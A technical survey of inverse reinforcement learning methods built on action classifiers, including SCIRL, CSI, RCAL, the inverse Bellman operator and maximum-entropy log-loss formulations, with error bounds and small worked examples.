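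Let R be the reward that SCIRL returns, V* the optimal value under R, and V_E the expert's value under R. Klein and colleagues prove that, on average over the states the expert visits in the long run,

0 ≤ E[V*(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ C/(1 − γ) × ( ε_Q + 2γ‖R‖ε_c/(1 − γ) ),

where ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward.

The classification error ε_c is the fraction of those states in which the classifier picks a different action from the expert. The term ε_Q measures the effect of errors in μ̂, the estimate of μ. At each state, the error in an action's score is θ·(μ̂ − μ), and ε_Q is the average gap between the largest and smallest of these errors across actions. An error that raises all the scores in a state equally does not change ε_Q.

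The concentration coefficient C measures how far other policies can move from the expert's long-run distribution over states. Let c(t) be the largest factor by which any sequence of t policies, starting from that distribution, can raise a state's probability above its starting value. Then C = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ c(t). It is at least 1, and it is infinite if the expert never visits some reachable state in the long run. This happens in the two-state world, where the deterministic expert settles in B, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. SCIRL with the exact μ still finds (−1, 1) from the single pair "B, stay", because that pair already implies that B is better than A.

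The proof starts with the amount the expert could gain by deviating from its policy for one step and then returning to it. The shortfall V* − V_E is at most the discounted sum of these one-step gains along the path of an optimal policy. That policy may often visit states that the expert rarely visits, so the factor C/(1 − γ) is used to convert the sum into an average over the states the expert visits.

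It then splits the one-step gain into two parts, the gain of the best deviation over the classifier's action and the gain of the classifier's action over the expert's. The first part comes only from errors in the scores and is at most the gap between the largest and smallest error, which averages to ε_Q. The second part can be positive only where the classifier and expert choose different actions, which happens in a fraction ε_c of states. Both actions earn the same immediate reward because the reward depends on the state alone, so their values differ only through discounted future rewards. That difference is at most 2γ‖R‖/(1 − γ), since every value lies within ‖R‖/(1 − γ) of zero.

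The bound has large constants. With γ = 0.9, an exact μ and the most favourable C of 1, it is 180‖R‖ε_c. No policy can fall short by more than 20‖R‖, so the bound is informative only for error rates below about 11 percent. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 1 percent. Piot and colleagues point out that their bound for plain behaviour cloning has no such coefficient when the states come from the expert's long-run distribution, so in theory estimating a reward only adds errors. However, the cloning bound limits the learner's loss under the true reward, whereas the SCIRL bound limits the expert's loss under the learned reward. A small SCIRL bound therefore does not guarantee that an agent optimising the learned reward does well under the true one.

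The zero reward satisfies the theorem trivially, because both sides of the bound are zero however badly the classifier performs. Klein and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to end with zero weights. They also note that rescaling θ rescales both sides equally, so one can require ‖θ‖ = 1. This constraint excludes the zero reward but not a constant one, which also makes every action equally good. With an accurate μ, the hinge loss penalizes both rewards.

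The theorem shows that with the exact μ and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is optimal. Klein and colleagues also state that it is the only optimal policy, but this holds only if the expert's action scores strictly higher than every other action in every state. The proof in Klein's thesis implicitly assumes that exactly one action always has the highest score. If two actions tie and the classifier picks the expert's, its error is zero but both actions are optimal. A hinge loss below 1 in every state is enough to rule out ties with the expert's action.

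### Learning from expert data alone

Recordings of an expert usually contain only the expert's own actions. The learner can estimate μ for those actions, for instance by summing the discounted features along the rest of the recorded trajectory. Klein warns that this estimate gets worse towards the end of a recording and is noisy when transitions are random. The recording provides no estimate for actions the expert never took.

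Klein and colleagues fill the gap with a heuristic. They assume that a wrong action merely delays the expert by one step, during which no features accrue, so that

μ̂(s, other action) = γμ̂(s, expert's action).

Klein illustrates the assumption with a driving-school car that has dual controls. If a prankster in the passenger seat briefly tugs at the wheel, the expert corrects the car and carries on. The assumption is unsuitable for systems in which a small mistake leads to a state that is hard to leave. The theorem also does not cover this assumption, and it provides no useful guarantee when ε_Q may be large.

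In the two-state world, the heuristic gives (0.5, 0.5) for "stay" in A and (0, 1) for "move" in B. The margins now require R(A) + R(B) ≥ 2 and R(B) ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 1). The classifier has zero hinge loss on its own inputs, but the reward is constant, so every policy is optimal.

The heuristic correctly treats staying in A as a one-step delay, but it omits the step itself, which the agent spends in A. More generally, under the heuristic the expert's action outscores the others by at least 1 exactly when (1 − γ)V_E(s) ≥ 1. The classifier therefore no longer compares the states that different actions lead to. It only requires the expert's value to be high enough in every recorded state, which a constant reward of 1 always achieves.

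A single recorded instance of "stay" in A would restore the true μ for that action, and therefore the requirement R(B) − R(A) ≥ 2. The solution would again be (−1, 1), even with the heuristic still in use for B. The classifier thus needs data on untried actions to distinguish a good destination from a place where the expert happened to be.

The heuristic can still produce useful rewards, because the penalty on large weights makes visit counts matter, rewarding the agent for being where the expert tends to be. When each feature marks one state, the solution is a sum of positive multiples of the recorded μ̂. States missing from the recording get zero reward, and no state gets a negative reward. With a strong penalty and a long recording that starts in A, B would get a larger weight than A because the expert spends more time in B.

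### The highway experiment and later tests

Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL with this heuristic on a driving simulator. A car on a three-lane highway can steer left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and it may leave the road on either side. The expert maximises a handcrafted reward that favours speed, penalises leaving the road and penalises collisions more. The reward features are 729 indicators, one for each combination of the car's 9 horizontal positions and 3 speeds with the 27 positions of the nearest other car. The discount factor is 0.9.

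The experimenters trained SCIRL on 9 to 400 transitions, from 3 trajectories of 3 steps to 20 trajectories of 20 steps, and repeated each test 50 times. They scored each method by the value of its policy under the expert's true reward, averaged over all states with equal weight. With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched the projection algorithm, and both came close to the expert. The projection algorithm had the exact model of the simulator and solved an MDP in each of its 70 iterations. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was roughly 100 times faster.

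The plain classifier used the same training method and indicators, with a separate copy of the indicators for each action. After 400 transitions it still did worse than SCIRL after about ten. The test was hard for the classifier because separate indicators prevent it from applying what it learns in one state to another, and 400 transitions cover at most 11 percent of the 3,645 state-action pairs. SCIRL also benefited because the experimenters used knowledge of the transitions to turn its reward into a policy.

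Klein's thesis includes a fairer comparison on the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car must first back up one slope to gain the momentum to climb the other. The classifier was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which treats nearby states alike. The demonstrations left out one region of positions and speeds, but test runs could start anywhere. SCIRL reached the goal faster with 30 transitions than the classifier did with 300. It also beat relative-entropy IRL, which had 5,000 additional transitions from random behaviour. Turning SCIRL's reward into a policy also used those random transitions, so the complete system needed more than expert data.

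Piot and colleagues also included SCIRL in their tests on 100 random MDPs, altering the transition probabilities of each MDP 50 times. With sparse or state-only rewards and long enough demonstrations, optimising SCIRL's reward in the altered MDP gave better results than using the original expert's policy, which no method that copies the expert could have done, however much data it had.

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) report a less favourable result for SCIRL in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*. They compared it with their own method on three standard control tasks, including mountain car, and gave all the IRL methods the same learned features and between 1 and 1,000 expert episodes. SCIRL did worse than a network that simply imitated the expert. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on least-squares estimates of μ, which get worse when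 the data cover few states and actions. They also report that the heuristic's settings were hard to tune. Their own method, which estimates μ with a neural network, did as well as the imitating network or better.

In all these versions, someone fixes φ first and the learner then computes μ from it. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) reverse this order in *PsiPhi-Learning*. They train a neural network for μ(s,a) together with the weights θ, by minimising the log-loss of the demonstrated actions under the score θ·μ(s,a). They then fit φ(s,a) to the difference between μ at one step and γ times μ at the next. Several demonstrators with different goals can share φ while each has its own θ. However, φ no longer restricts the reward to functions of the state, and Filos and colleagues prove only that the method recovers features up to potential-based shaping. With a single demonstrator, θ can be fixed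 at 1, so the network for μ is an ordinary Q-function learnt by classification, and φ is the reward computed from it.

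## Turning a classifier's scores into a reward

SCIRL accounts for future states in the classifier's features before training. One can also reverse the order, first training an ordinary action classifier on the expert's choices and then finding the reward that would make its scores the optimal Q-values. Exactly one reward does this, and computing it requires no planning.

### The inverse Bellman operator

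The Bellman optimality equation defines Q-values in terms of a reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[max over a′ of q(s′,a′)],

where q is any bounded score function and s′ is the state that follows a in s. This formula is the inverse Bellman operator.

Moving the last term to the other side gives q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max q(s′,·)], which is the Bellman optimality equation for r with q in place of Q. The only bounded solution to that equation is the optimal Q-function, so q is the optimal Q-function for r. Conversely, every bounded reward has one optimal Q-function, and the operator turns that function back into the reward. Score functions and rewards therefore correspond one to one.

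An agent that always takes a top-scoring action is greedy with respect to q and therefore optimal under r. So if the classifier ranks the expert's action first in every state, the expert is optimal under r. In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2017) use the bijection between q and r to show that imitation and IRL are equivalent, once both are suitably redefined.

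The bijection joins scores to rewards, not policies to rewards. In the two-state world, with γ = 0.5, these two sets of scores rank the deterministic expert's actions first:

| | A, move (expert) | A, stay | B, stay (expert) | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Their reward | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Q-values of the original reward | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Their reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

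The scores of 1 and 0 behave as Q-values. Under the reward derived from them, the expert earns 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 from either state, while deviating once earns −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. The hinge loss is no reason to prefer the original Q-values, since it is 0.5 for them and 0 for the scores of 1 and 0. Doubling the original Q-values only lowers their loss to the same 0.

In any MDP, scoring the expert's action 1 and every other action 0 gives a reward of 1 − γ for the expert's action and −γ for the others. The transitions don't affect the reward because the best score is 1 in every state. They can affect it only if the best score varies between states, but the expert's labels only compare actions within the same state.

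### Policies as sets of actions

Whether a policy is optimal depends on which actions it takes, not how often it takes them. *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (Geist, 2016) therefore replaces policies with set-policies, which assign a non-empty set of actions to each state. In each state, the expert's set-policy contains the actions the expert takes with positive probability, and a reward's set-policy contains the actions with the highest optimal Q-value.

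The usual definition of IRL requires the expert's sets to lie inside the reward's sets. The zero reward satisfies this definition because its sets contain every action. Geist offers two replacements. Exact IRL requires the two set-policies to be equal, and relaxed IRL requires the reward's sets to lie inside the expert's. If the expert is optimal for its true reward, either condition ensures that every action that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true one, so an agent that optimises the learned reward in the same MDP loses no value under the true reward. For a deterministic expert, the two conditions coincide because the only non-empty subset of a one-action set is the set itself, and the zero reward fails both.

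Some score functions give the top score in each state to exactly the expert's set of actions. Under the definitions above, the inverse Bellman operator maps these functions one-to-one onto the set of all rewards that solve exact IRL. An algorithm can therefore search among scores and convert the result into a reward, or, as SCIRL does, search among rewards and check how their Q-functions rank the actions.

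Set-policies suit experts who are indifferent between the actions they mix, but not experts who make mistakes. The random expert in the two-state world uses both actions in both states, so each of its sets contains both actions. Relaxed IRL then accepts any reward, and exact IRL accepts only rewards under which all actions tie. Neither uses the fact that the expert moves in A four times out of five. A soft version of the operator, based on the soft Bellman equation, keeps this information.

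### A classifier followed by a regression

The inverse Bellman operator averages over next states, which requires transition probabilities that the learner seldom has. CSI (cascaded supervised IRL), which Klein and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses recorded transitions instead:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's state-action pairs and keep its score function q.
2. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′), compute the target r̂ = q(s,a) − γ max q(s′,·).
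3. Fit a regression that predicts r̂ from s and a, and output it as the reward.

Each target is noisy but correct on average. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an action with a score of 2 leads equally often to two states, whose best scores are 1 and 3. The targets are 1.5 and 0.5, and their mean, 1, is the exact reward. The regression averages the targets and also estimates the reward for state-action pairs missing from the recordings.

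The transitions in step 2 can come from any behaviour, and it helps if they include actions the expert would not take. CSI works with any classifier that produces scores and any regression method, whereas SCIRL needs linear scores and an estimate of the feature expectation μ. But CSI trains its classifier without accounting for time, and uses the transitions only afterwards.

If only the expert's actions are recorded, the regression has no targets for other actions and may give them higher rewards than the expert's. Klein's heuristic prevents this by adding a target for every action the expert did not take in each recorded state. Each added target is the lowest of the expert's targets minus 1. With scores of 1 and 0 this happens to be exact, because the expert's targets are all 1 − γ and subtracting 1 gives −γ. It is not exact with the original Q-values of the two-state world, where the expert's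 targets are 0 in A and 1 in B. Both untried actions then get −1, although their true rewards are 0 and 1.

Klein also gives an error bound, which covers CSI without the heuristic. As in the SCIRL bound, the values are those under the learned reward, and the average runs over the states the expert visits in the long run:

0 ≤ E[V*(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ ( ε_c Δq + ε_R (1 + C*) ) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_c is the classifier's error rate, and Δq is the largest difference between two actions' scores in the same state. The regression error ε_R is the mean absolute error over the expert's states, with actions chosen to make it as large as possible. The coefficient C* measures how far the state distribution of an optimal policy for the learned reward is from the expert's.

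The terms come from comparing the exact reward that corresponds to q with the regression's approximation of it. Under the exact reward, the classifier's policy is optimal, and the expert loses value only where its action differs from the classifier's, by at most Δq each time. The discounted total is at most ε_cΔq/(1 − γ). Switching to the approximate reward changes the expert's value by at most ε_R/(1 − γ) and the optimal policy's value by at most C*ε_R/(1 − γ).

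C* is never larger than SCIRL's coefficient, which allows for the worst possible sequence of policies, and it equals 1 if the expert's policy is the optimal one. Klein also considers the regression error easier to control than the error in estimating μ. However, Δq can include another factor of 1/(1 − γ), since Q-values may be larger than rewards by that factor.

When the scores are 1 and 0 and the regression is perfect, the bound is an equality. The optimal value is 1 in every state, and each disagreement with the classifier lowers the expert's value by exactly 1, so the expert's average shortfall is ε_c/(1 − γ). The guarantee is then just the classifier's error rate, rescaled, and provides no further evidence about what the expert wanted.

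Klein tested CSI on the mountain-car and highway problems with expert data alone, using the heuristic. On mountain car, CSI used a support vector machine for classification and support vector regression for the regression step. With 10 transitions, less than one complete drive to the goal, CSI did significantly better than SCIRL (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). With 30, 100 and 300 transitions, the two did not differ significantly at the 1 percent level, and both came close to the expert. On the highway, CSI and SCIRL were indistinguishable with 9 transitions, and CSI was significantly better with 49 or more, though by a small margin.

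### Whether the reward adds anything to the classifier

A reward computed from a classifier does not by itself add anything that the classifier lacked. If an agent computes the exact reward for q and then solves the same MDP exactly, it gets q back and acts just as the classifier does, mistakes included. The reward can improve on the classifier only if something differs between computing the reward and planning with it. The regression may simplify the reward, the planner may have transition data that the classifier did not use, or the transitions may have changed.

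In the highway test, the first stage of CSI was the same indicator-based classifier that had done so badly on its own, but the resulting policy was far better than the classifier's. The regression had targets only for recorded states. In other states, the planner determined the actions using the exact transition probabilities.

Piot and colleagues (2013) tested more systematically when a reward is worth estimating, although they used SCIRL and relative-entropy IRL, not CSI. They generated 100 random MDPs, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states for every state-action pair. For each MDP they drew 100 sets of expert data, each a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, so each point on their curves summarises 10,000 runs. Relative-entropy IRL also received 50 random trajectories of 10 steps. They measured the fraction of the expert's value that the learner lost,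 averaged equally over all states. The classifier minimised a hinge loss over a table with one score per state-action pair, so that the choice of features would not favour any method.

The classifier performed better when every state-action pair had its own random reward, and IRL performed better when the reward was sparse (non-zero for at most one pair in 50) or depended only on the state. When every pair has its own reward, a wrong action loses little reward because the next state offers similar rewards. Such a reward is also hard to estimate because it consists of 250 to 1,000 unrelated numbers, compared with 50 to 100 for a state-only reward. With a state-only reward, an action matters only through the states it leads to, and one wrong action can lead the agent through a series of bad states. Even after Piot and colleagues changed the transition probabilities, the classifier still performed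 better when every pair had its own reward.

These results support estimating a reward when it is simpler than the policy it explains, but they do not isolate the reward's contribution. A table of scores has no information about how to act in states that the expert's trajectory missed, and the measure gave those states full weight. The IRL methods could use the exact transition probabilities to plan in those states.

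*Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) experimentally compares IRL algorithms derived from the set-policy framework with more common algorithms that match the expert's trajectories. The set-policy algorithms outperformed both standard IRL and standard imitation, and their solutions were more robust. The gain over imitation is further evidence against the objection in practice, though the identity still holds when the reward and the planning are both exact.

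### Penalising the implied reward

If the benefit comes from transition data and a preference for simple rewards, a classifier can have both without a separate planning step. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, add the size of the implied reward to the training loss. Their algorithm, RCAL, minimises

J(q) = (1/N_E) Σ { max over a of [q(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a)] − q(sᵢ,aᵢ) } + (λ/N_P) Σ |q(sⱼ,aⱼ) − γ max q(s′ⱼ,·)|.

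The first sum is the hinge loss over N_E expert pairs. The second adds up the absolute values of the targets that CSI would compute for N_P recorded transitions, which can come from any behaviour. Unlike ordinary regularisation, which favours small or smooth scores, this penalty favours scores whose reward is zero in most places, on the assumption that the expert's true reward is sparse.

In the two-state world, with one recorded transition for each state-action pair and λ = 0.1, the minimum is as follows:

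| | A, move (expert) | A, stay | B, stay (expert) | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Implied reward | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Scores of 1 and 0 also have zero hinge loss, but the absolute values of their rewards sum to 2, compared with 4/3 here. The penalty breaks the tie in favor of the smaller sum, so B's best score is now higher than A's, although no label required this.

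The penalty helps in states where the expert gave no label. Suppose we add a state C, from which "left" leads to A and "right" leads to B. The recordings contain both transitions but no expert action in C. The penalty is smallest when each score in C equals γ times the best score at the next state, so "left" gets 1/3 and "right" gets 2/3, and the classifier chooses "right". Without the penalty, a classifier that stores its scores in a table would have no basis for choosing between the two actions.

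Piot and colleagues minimise J by boosting, which builds the score function as a weighted sum of classification trees and so needs no hand-picked features. Each round trains a new tree to correct the current scores, using training data that includes examples made from unlabelled transitions. If a transition's implied reward is positive, it contributes two weighted examples, one that lowers q(s,a) and another, with γ times the weight, that raises the best score at s′. If the implied reward is negative, the first example raises q(s,a) and the second lowers the best score at s′.

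The penalty takes absolute values before averaging over next states, so it is too strict when transitions are random. If an action's targets are 1 and −1 equally often, its exact reward is 0 but its average penalty is 1. With enough data, a small penalty guarantees a small average reward in absolute terms, but the converse is false. The maximum inside the absolute value also makes J non-convex, so boosting may not find the global minimum.

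Piot and colleagues ran RCAL with 30 trees on the highway problem, this time giving every method the same recorded data. With only five expert trajectories, RCAL did better than the same boosted classifier without the penalty. The IRL methods failed because the algorithm that computed policies from their rewards did not converge on so little data. With 100 random trajectories of 10 steps added, RCAL and SCIRL performed about equally well, and RCAL did much better than the unpenalised classifier.

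The next experiment used 100 random MDPs with up to 100,000 states, in which each action leads to a cluster of neighbouring states and one state in ten has a reward of 1. RCAL did slightly better than the boosted classifier with expert data alone, and it clearly beat all the other methods once random transitions were available. Planning failures again hurt the IRL methods, and unsuitable features may have too, so their poor results do not show that the rewards they learned were bad.

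The advantage is understandably small with expert data alone. If the scores were stored in a table, giving 0 to each of the expert's recorded actions and −1 to each alternative would make both the hinge loss and the penalty zero, so the penalty would not affect any decision. Any benefit must come from how the trees extend scores to other states.

Geist notes that RCAL has no theoretical guarantee and that, like other methods that output a policy, it performs poorly when the transitions change. Optimising its implied reward after the change may not help either. In the rewired two-state world, leaving A gives a reward of −2/3, and the reward of 2/3 for the next action in B is worth only 1/3 after discounting, so an agent that optimised this reward would stay in A.

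## Log-loss classification and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Set-policies don't record how often an expert takes each action, such as the random expert's 0.8 probability of moving in A and 0.9 probability of staying in B. A classifier trained with the log-loss keeps this information, because its probabilities approach the expert's if it is flexible and has enough data. One can infer a reward from these probabilities by modeling the expert as a softmax agent. Both the entropy bonus and the economists' hidden shocks lead to this model.

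### Two derivations of the softmax policy

With an entropy bonus, the agent chooses action probabilities p(a) in each state to maximise

Σ p(a)Q(s,a) + H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

is the entropy. Let Z = Σ exp Q(s,a), and let π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a)/Z be the softmax policy. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

log Z − Σ p(a) log [p(a)/π(a|s)].

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from π, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by choosing p = π, which gives it a value of log Z. Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with log Z gives the soft Bellman equation.

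With a weight β on the entropy, the action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β). The policy becomes greedy as β shrinks to zero and uniform as β grows. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) fixes β = 1, which loses little generality because multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The agent in the economists' account never randomises. In the dynamic discrete-choice model that Rust introduced in 1987, action a pays r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the agent sees before choosing and the observer never sees. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). The probability that none of the totals exceeds x is then the product

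Π exp(−exp(Q(s,a) − x)) = exp(−Z exp(−x)).

The best total also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Z, so its expected value is log Z plus the mean of one shock. Shifting the shocks to have mean zero removes the extra term and leaves the soft Bellman equation. Action a has the best total with probability exp Q(s,a)/Z, which is the softmax policy again.

The shocks also explain the entropy bonus, which is the average shock to the chosen action. Kang derives the expected total of the chosen action, which implies that when the agent chooses a in state s, the shock to a averages −log π(a|s). If the random expert is such an agent, it moves in B one time in ten, and the shock to "move" then averages 2.30. When it stays, the shock to "stay" averages 0.11. The overall average is 0.33, the entropy of the expert's policy in B.

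Rawat and Rust interpret the entropy term as the expected value of the part of the reward that only the agent observes. IRL researchers instead treat it as a direct preference for random policies, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should have that preference. Entropy can also represent the effort of gathering information about the options, though the derivation they know of covers a single choice, not a sequence. The economists' interpretation requires a strong assumption, that the unobserved part of the reward at each step depends on the past only through the current state. A driver who is in a hurry all day violates this assumption, because the hurry is hidden from the observer and affects every turn.

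### Economists' algorithms as classifiers

Under a softmax policy, log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). Hotz and Miller used this inversion in 1993 to infer differences in value directly from observed choice frequencies, which a log-loss classifier estimates. For the random expert, the better action has a Q-value higher by log 4 ≈ 1.39 in A and by log 9 ≈ 2.20 in B.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that four algorithms, three of them from economics, belong to one class. Each maximises the expected log-probability of the expert's actions under a policy proportional to exp Q̃(s,a), where

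Q̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q̃(s′,a′) − log π̃(a′|s′)]

and π̃ is the policy that chooses every action after the first. Each algorithm is thus a log-loss classifier with Q̃ as its score. The algorithms differ in their choice of π̃.

| Algorithm | Policy π̃ for later actions | Work in each gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | The learner's current policy | Solve the soft Bellman equation |
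| Nested fixed point (Rust) | The learner's current policy | Solve the soft Bellman equation |
| Conditional choice probabilities (Hotz and Miller) | An estimate of the expert's policy | Multiply by precomputed matrices |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | The same estimate, then the policy from the previous round | Multiply by precomputed matrices |

Hotz and Miller's method is closely related to SCIRL. When the reward is linear and π̃ is the expert's policy, the score becomes θ·μ(s,a) + e(s,a), where μ is the feature expectation and e is the expected discounted entropy of the expert's later choices. Since e does not depend on θ, the method trains a classifier on SCIRL's features with a fixed offset added to each score. It uses the log-loss instead of the hinge loss that Klein and colleagues used.

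Avoiding the soft Bellman equation makes training much faster. On a 64-by-64 grid, Sanghvi and colleagues needed 10,699 seconds to train maximum causal entropy IRL and 104 seconds for the Hotz–Miller method. The loss of accuracy depended on the features. In a grid world with only three features (path, obstacle and goal), maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few trajectories and the two approximate methods did poorly. Maximum causal entropy IRL needs only the expert's average feature totals, which can be estimated well from a few trajectories, while the approximations need an estimate of the expert's policy throughout the state space. On a mountain-car problem with a separate feature for each of 10,000 states, all the methods did poorly with fewer than about 400 trajectories and equally well with more.

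### The log-policy reward

The softmax model has a simple solution that requires neither planning nor transition data. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and let the reward be

r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

If the reward is log π(a|s) and the soft value of every state is zero, then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + γ × 0 = log π(a|s). The soft value computed from these Q-values is log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. The soft Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so the soft value of every state is indeed zero. The softmax of these Q-values is π itself, so π is soft-optimal for the reward log π(a|s), whatever the transitions and the discount factor.

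The soft inverse Bellman operator leads to the same result. It maps a score function q to q(s,a) − γ E[log Σ exp q(s′,·)]. If the scores are log-probabilities, the subtracted term is zero and the operator returns the scores unchanged. The log-probabilities from a trained probabilistic classifier of actions are therefore already a valid reward.

For the random expert, the reward is as follows:

| | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move |
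|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

The expert's average reward is −0.50 in A and −0.33 in B, and its entropy bonus is 0.50 in A and 0.33 in B. The reward and bonus sum to zero in each state, which confirms that the soft values are zero. Any other policy falls short of this total by its KL divergence from the expert's policy. For instance, an agent that chose evenly in A would have an average reward of −0.92 and an entropy bonus of 0.69, which leaves it 0.22 short.

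The identity does not extend to a deterministic expert, because such an expert gives some actions probability zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity. No bounded reward makes a softmax agent fully deterministic, and a classifier trained on this expert with the log-loss alone would keep increasing the gap between the score of the expert's action and the scores of the others.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the log-policy reward maximises the likelihood when there are no other restrictions on the reward. It also notes that such a reward can explain any policy with positive probabilities, even if the agent does not behave at all as the model assumes. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal.

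The log-policy reward is still useful for comparing policies in the MDP where the expert acted. If the expert is a softmax agent, log π differs from its true reward only by potential-based shaping, which changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the differences in value between policies are correct. For example, starting in A, an agent that moves to B and stays there gets 2.89 more reward than one that stays in A forever, both under log π and under any true reward that would produce the random expert's behaviour.

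This guarantee no longer holds when the transitions change. In the rewired world, the soft values under log π are still zero, so the agent still chooses "move" in A with probability 0.8 and "stay" in B with probability 0.9. These choices now keep it in A and take it out of B. In the long run, it would spend 82 percent of its time in A, although the expert spent 89 percent in B. Recovering a reward that transfers requires another condition for choosing among the rewards that fit.

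### When likelihood and min-max IRL agree

The log-policy reward comes from a classifier that can represent any policy. In practice, an IRL method often searches a restricted class of rewards, such as linear ones, and its usual objective is not the log-loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, establish when the two objectives agree. Their trajectories have T steps and no discounting, and β is the weight on the entropy. Let J*(r) be the highest attainable sum of expected reward and entropy bonus under r, and let p_r be the policy that attains it. Given n recorded trajectories, min-max IRL chooses the reward that minimises

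J*(r) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ),

where the second term is the expert's average total reward. The name reflects the fact that J*(r) is itself a maximum over policies. Maximum likelihood instead minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_r(aₜ|sₜ),

the log-loss of a classifier whose scores are the soft Q-values for r.

A short calculation connects them. Let Vₜ be the soft value with the steps from t onwards still to come. For a softmax policy,

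−β log p_r(aₜ|sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − r(sₜ,aₜ) − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)].

Define the luck of a transition as δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)], the amount by which the state reached is better than the average state that could have followed. Replacing the expectation with Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − δₜ and adding up the steps makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

−β Σₜ log p_r(aₜ|sₜ) = J*(r) − Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ δₜ.

The last sum also includes δ₀, the luck of the starting state. So on every trajectory, β times the log-loss equals the min-max loss plus the total luck.

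| Setting | Total luck | Relation between the objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the expert's whole distribution | Zero on average | Equivalent |
| Finite sample, deterministic start and transitions | Zero on every trajectory | Equivalent |
| Finite sample, random transitions | Generally not zero, and different for each reward | Different |
| Any data, with rewards of the form β log p | Zero, because all soft values are zero | Equivalent |

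The first row holds even if no reward in the class fits the expert, because luck averages to zero however the expert chooses its actions. Sanghvi and colleagues' equivalence between Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL belongs in this row, because their objective is an expectation over the expert's distribution. On a finite sample with random transitions, the two algorithms can return different rewards.

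The second row connects action classifiers with the trajectory classifiers of structured prediction. With deterministic transitions and β = 1, the product of the action probabilities along a trajectory is exp(Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V₁(s₁)). This is the trajectory-level maximum-entropy model, with exp V₁(s₁) as its normalising constant. Action-level models therefore have no label bias if their scores are soft Q-values. For example, if three equally good routes leave a town and two share their first road, the soft Q-value of that road is log 2 higher than that of the other road. The softmax gives the shared road a probability of two thirds, so each route has a probability of one third.

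In the last row, p ranges over a class of policies whose log-probabilities are bounded, and the candidate rewards are β log p. Minimising the log-loss over this class is ordinary behaviour cloning. By the theorem, it is also min-max IRL, on any data set and with any transitions. The reward class is unusual because each reward in it makes all states equally valuable.

### Why random transitions break convexity

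The min-max loss is convex in the reward r. For a fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is an affine function of r. J*(r) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex. Subtracting the expert's total reward, which is linear in r, preserves convexity.

Each step's log-loss contains one convex function, Vₜ(sₜ), minus another, E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]. The next step's loss adds back the value of the state that was reached, Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁). This cancels the subtracted term if transitions are deterministic. If they are random, the subtracted term is an average over several possible states, and the difference left over is the luck term, which may not be convex.

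Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with β = 1. The agent starts in state x. Action a leads to state y for certain, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second step can pay a reward, and only for action a, which pays θ_x in x and θ_y in y. The data consist of a single trajectory in which the expert chose b, landed in y and then chose a. The losses for two rewards and the point halfway between them are:

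| Reward (θ_x, θ_y) | Min-max loss | Luck | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Midpoint (−1, 3) | 0.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |

The log-loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. The min-max loss is lower at the midpoint than at either end.

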